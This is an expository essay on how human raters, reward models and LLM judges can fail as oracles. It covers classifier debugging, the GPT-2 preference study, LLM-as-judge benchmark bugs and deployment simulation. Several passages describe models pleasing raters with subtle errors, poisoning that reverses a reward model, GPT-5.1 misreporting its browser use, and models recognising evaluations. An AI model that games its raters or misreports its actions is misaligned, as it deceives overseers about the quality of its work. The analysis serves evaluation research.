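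| Messages highlighted for the participant | Average failures found |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| Those with the least confident predictions | 12.2 |
| Those least like the training data | 10.3 |
| Those with the fewest relevant words | 10.0 |

Guidance clearly helped, but even with the best version, participants missed more than half of the failures. When they firmly approved a topic, it matched the message's original newsgroup 94% of the time, though approving all 200 messages without reading them would have been right 85% of the time. Their firm "wrong" marks were correct by the same standard 77% of the time and their "maybe wrong" marks only 43%, perhaps because some people used "maybe wrong" as a reminder to come back later.

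Highlighting uncertain predictions can leave confident mistakes unnoticed. One short message from a religious newsgroup asked for information about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, and the classifier confidently filed it under computers. Only 9 of 24 participants found this mistake when the interface highlighted uncertain predictions, compared with 19 of 23 when it highlighted messages with few relevant words.

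The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the paper's title. If the user were the only possible oracle, nobody could have determined that 6% of the approvals were mistaken. Groce and colleagues could measure this because they chose a task whose correct answers did not depend on the user. Their position is convincing for questions of preference, such as which messages should interrupt somebody at work, but much weaker for questions of fact. A neighbour may be happy with the botanist's classifier even though it labels a poisonous plant as edible.

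A user's verdict is also about the model. A message may be misfiled because of a fault in the learner, too few examples or an ambiguous text, and the user usually can't tell which.

### Ratings in place of labels

Training on human preferences uses people's ratings the way ordinary supervised learning uses labels. The GPT-2 project also showed how this can go wrong even when the code works. The team trained the model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But the model was mostly copying, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for the posts and 98% for the articles.

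The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but none to penalise copying. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that they saved time with a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it." They also preferred a copy of the first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles. The researchers disagreed, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

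Copying did have an advantage, since the researchers judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The copying model scored lower than the other model on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, but the labellers preferred it. Someone who mainly wants true statements might side with the labellers. More labels would have measured the labellers' taste more precisely, but would not have settled whose taste should count.

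Ziegler and colleagues also admit that the task was hard for honest labellers, themselves included. Each of the four summaries might have a different weakness, and people weigh accuracy against coverage differently. Disagreement is therefore normal, which makes careless labellers hard to detect.

Ratings can also become less reliable when a program optimises for them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, 20 obviously wrong and 10 subtly wrong. A rater approves all the right answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 90% of the subtly wrong ones. The rater therefore approves 81 answers, 11 of them wrong. If training turns every obvious mistake into a subtle one, the rater approves 97 answers, 27 of them wrong. Approval rises by 16 points, but the model still gets only 70 questions right.

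The reward model is another weak point because it is also learned. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that further training on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain reversed a leading reward model's preferences in seven others. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model that the reward model was built from. The outcome resembles OpenAI's sign error, but the cause was in the data, so reviewing the code would not have helped. Testing the reward model on trusted pairs from other domains would have exposed the reversal at once.

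### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a language model instead of people to judge answers. To test such a judge, researchers typically show it a right answer and a wrong one and count how often it picks the right one. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) built a test of this kind in Turkish, using another language model to write the answers. The judge GLM-5.2 picked the right answer in about 64% of the Turkish pairs, compared with 96% in an English set.

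The gap remained after every check Ballı tried. It appeared first with 50 pairs and again with 500. When Gemini, instead of DeepSeek, wrote the answers, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%, which looked like a real interaction between the writing model and the judge. Ballı also had an explanation, based on GLM's limited training in languages other than Chinese and English.

Ballı then read the answers. The program had applied its five-token limit for the judges' one-letter verdicts to DeepSeek's answers as well. Of the supposedly wrong answers, 81% began with a cut-off filler such as the Turkish for "of course", and 12.2% repeated the right answer word for word, so no judge could have told those pairs apart. After Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and tightened the prompt, GLM's accuracy was 100%. A majority vote would have largely hidden the fault, because at least two of the three judges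 picked the right answer in 96.2% of the faulty pairs.

The fault also distorted a real preference. As a judge, DeepSeek chose the version with a bullet point 81% of the time when the answers were long, but less than half the time when they were only one or two words.

Ballı argues that the way researchers make wrong answers determines whether they can check those answers. If a program makes a wrong answer by changing a number in the right one, another program can compare the two. In a test on 50 sentences, Ballı deliberately skipped the change in 20, and the comparison caught all 20. If a language model writes the wrong answer freely, Ballı sees no mechanical way to tell a truncated answer from a short one.

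The contrast is real but overstated. The test's comparison only detects wrong answers that are identical to the right one. It would also have caught the 12.2% of copies in the original data, but not an answer cut off after two words. Repeating the change and comparing the results would catch a cut-off answer, but only where a fixed rule makes the change. A simple length check would also have signalled a problem. Ballı had noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, but used the difference to help explain GLM's poor performance.

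Ballı now recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from every source before calculating anything. If a proportion *p* of the items is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Thirteen items are enough for a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects 30% of the data. A fault in 10% takes 44 items, and one in 1% takes 459. This is good advice for faults that are easy to spot, since anybody who reads Turkish can see that "of course" is not an answer. Reading helps much less when the reader can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

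### Answers the judge could not have produced

A judge can sometimes check an answer without being able to find it. Freivalds's method checks a matrix product with far less work than computing it would take, and the proof assistant Lean checks proofs that its users could not have written. Most summaries and advice have no comparable check.

One approach is to ask labellers an easier question. Ziegler and colleagues suggest having them describe a problem with a summary instead of choosing the best of four. Two labellers may disagree about which problem is worst and still agree that each has found a real one. The labeller then acts as a partial oracle, who can reject a summary without knowing what the ideal one is, but only if they can see the problem.

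Another proposal is debate, in which models argue for different answers in front of a judge. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Perez and others in which having debaters quote from a source text improved generalisation in question answering. A judge can look up a quotation without reading the whole text. But a genuine quotation can still mislead, so the judge depends on the other debater to supply the missing context.

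A judge can also check how a model reached its answer. An auditor can catch GPT-5.1 using its browser as a calculator by comparing the record of what the browser did with the model's account of it, without knowing the right answer to the user's question. This kind of check catches false claims about the model's own actions, but it would miss an honest mistake in a difficult argument.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, deals with a different limit, that tests may not resemble real use. It estimates how often a model will misbehave after release by simulating its deployment. Its estimates were substantially better than the alternatives for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The models recognised the simulation as a test about as often as they mistook real use for one, which was not true of traditional evaluations.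 But a person or program still has to recognise misbehaviour to count it.

Researchers can measure a judge's reliability on difficult questions by asking questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Groce and colleagues did this on a small scale when they compared participants' marks with the original newsgroups. For questions that nobody can yet answer, researchers have to assume that the judge's error rate stays about the same, and they can't test that assumption until somebody finds the answers.
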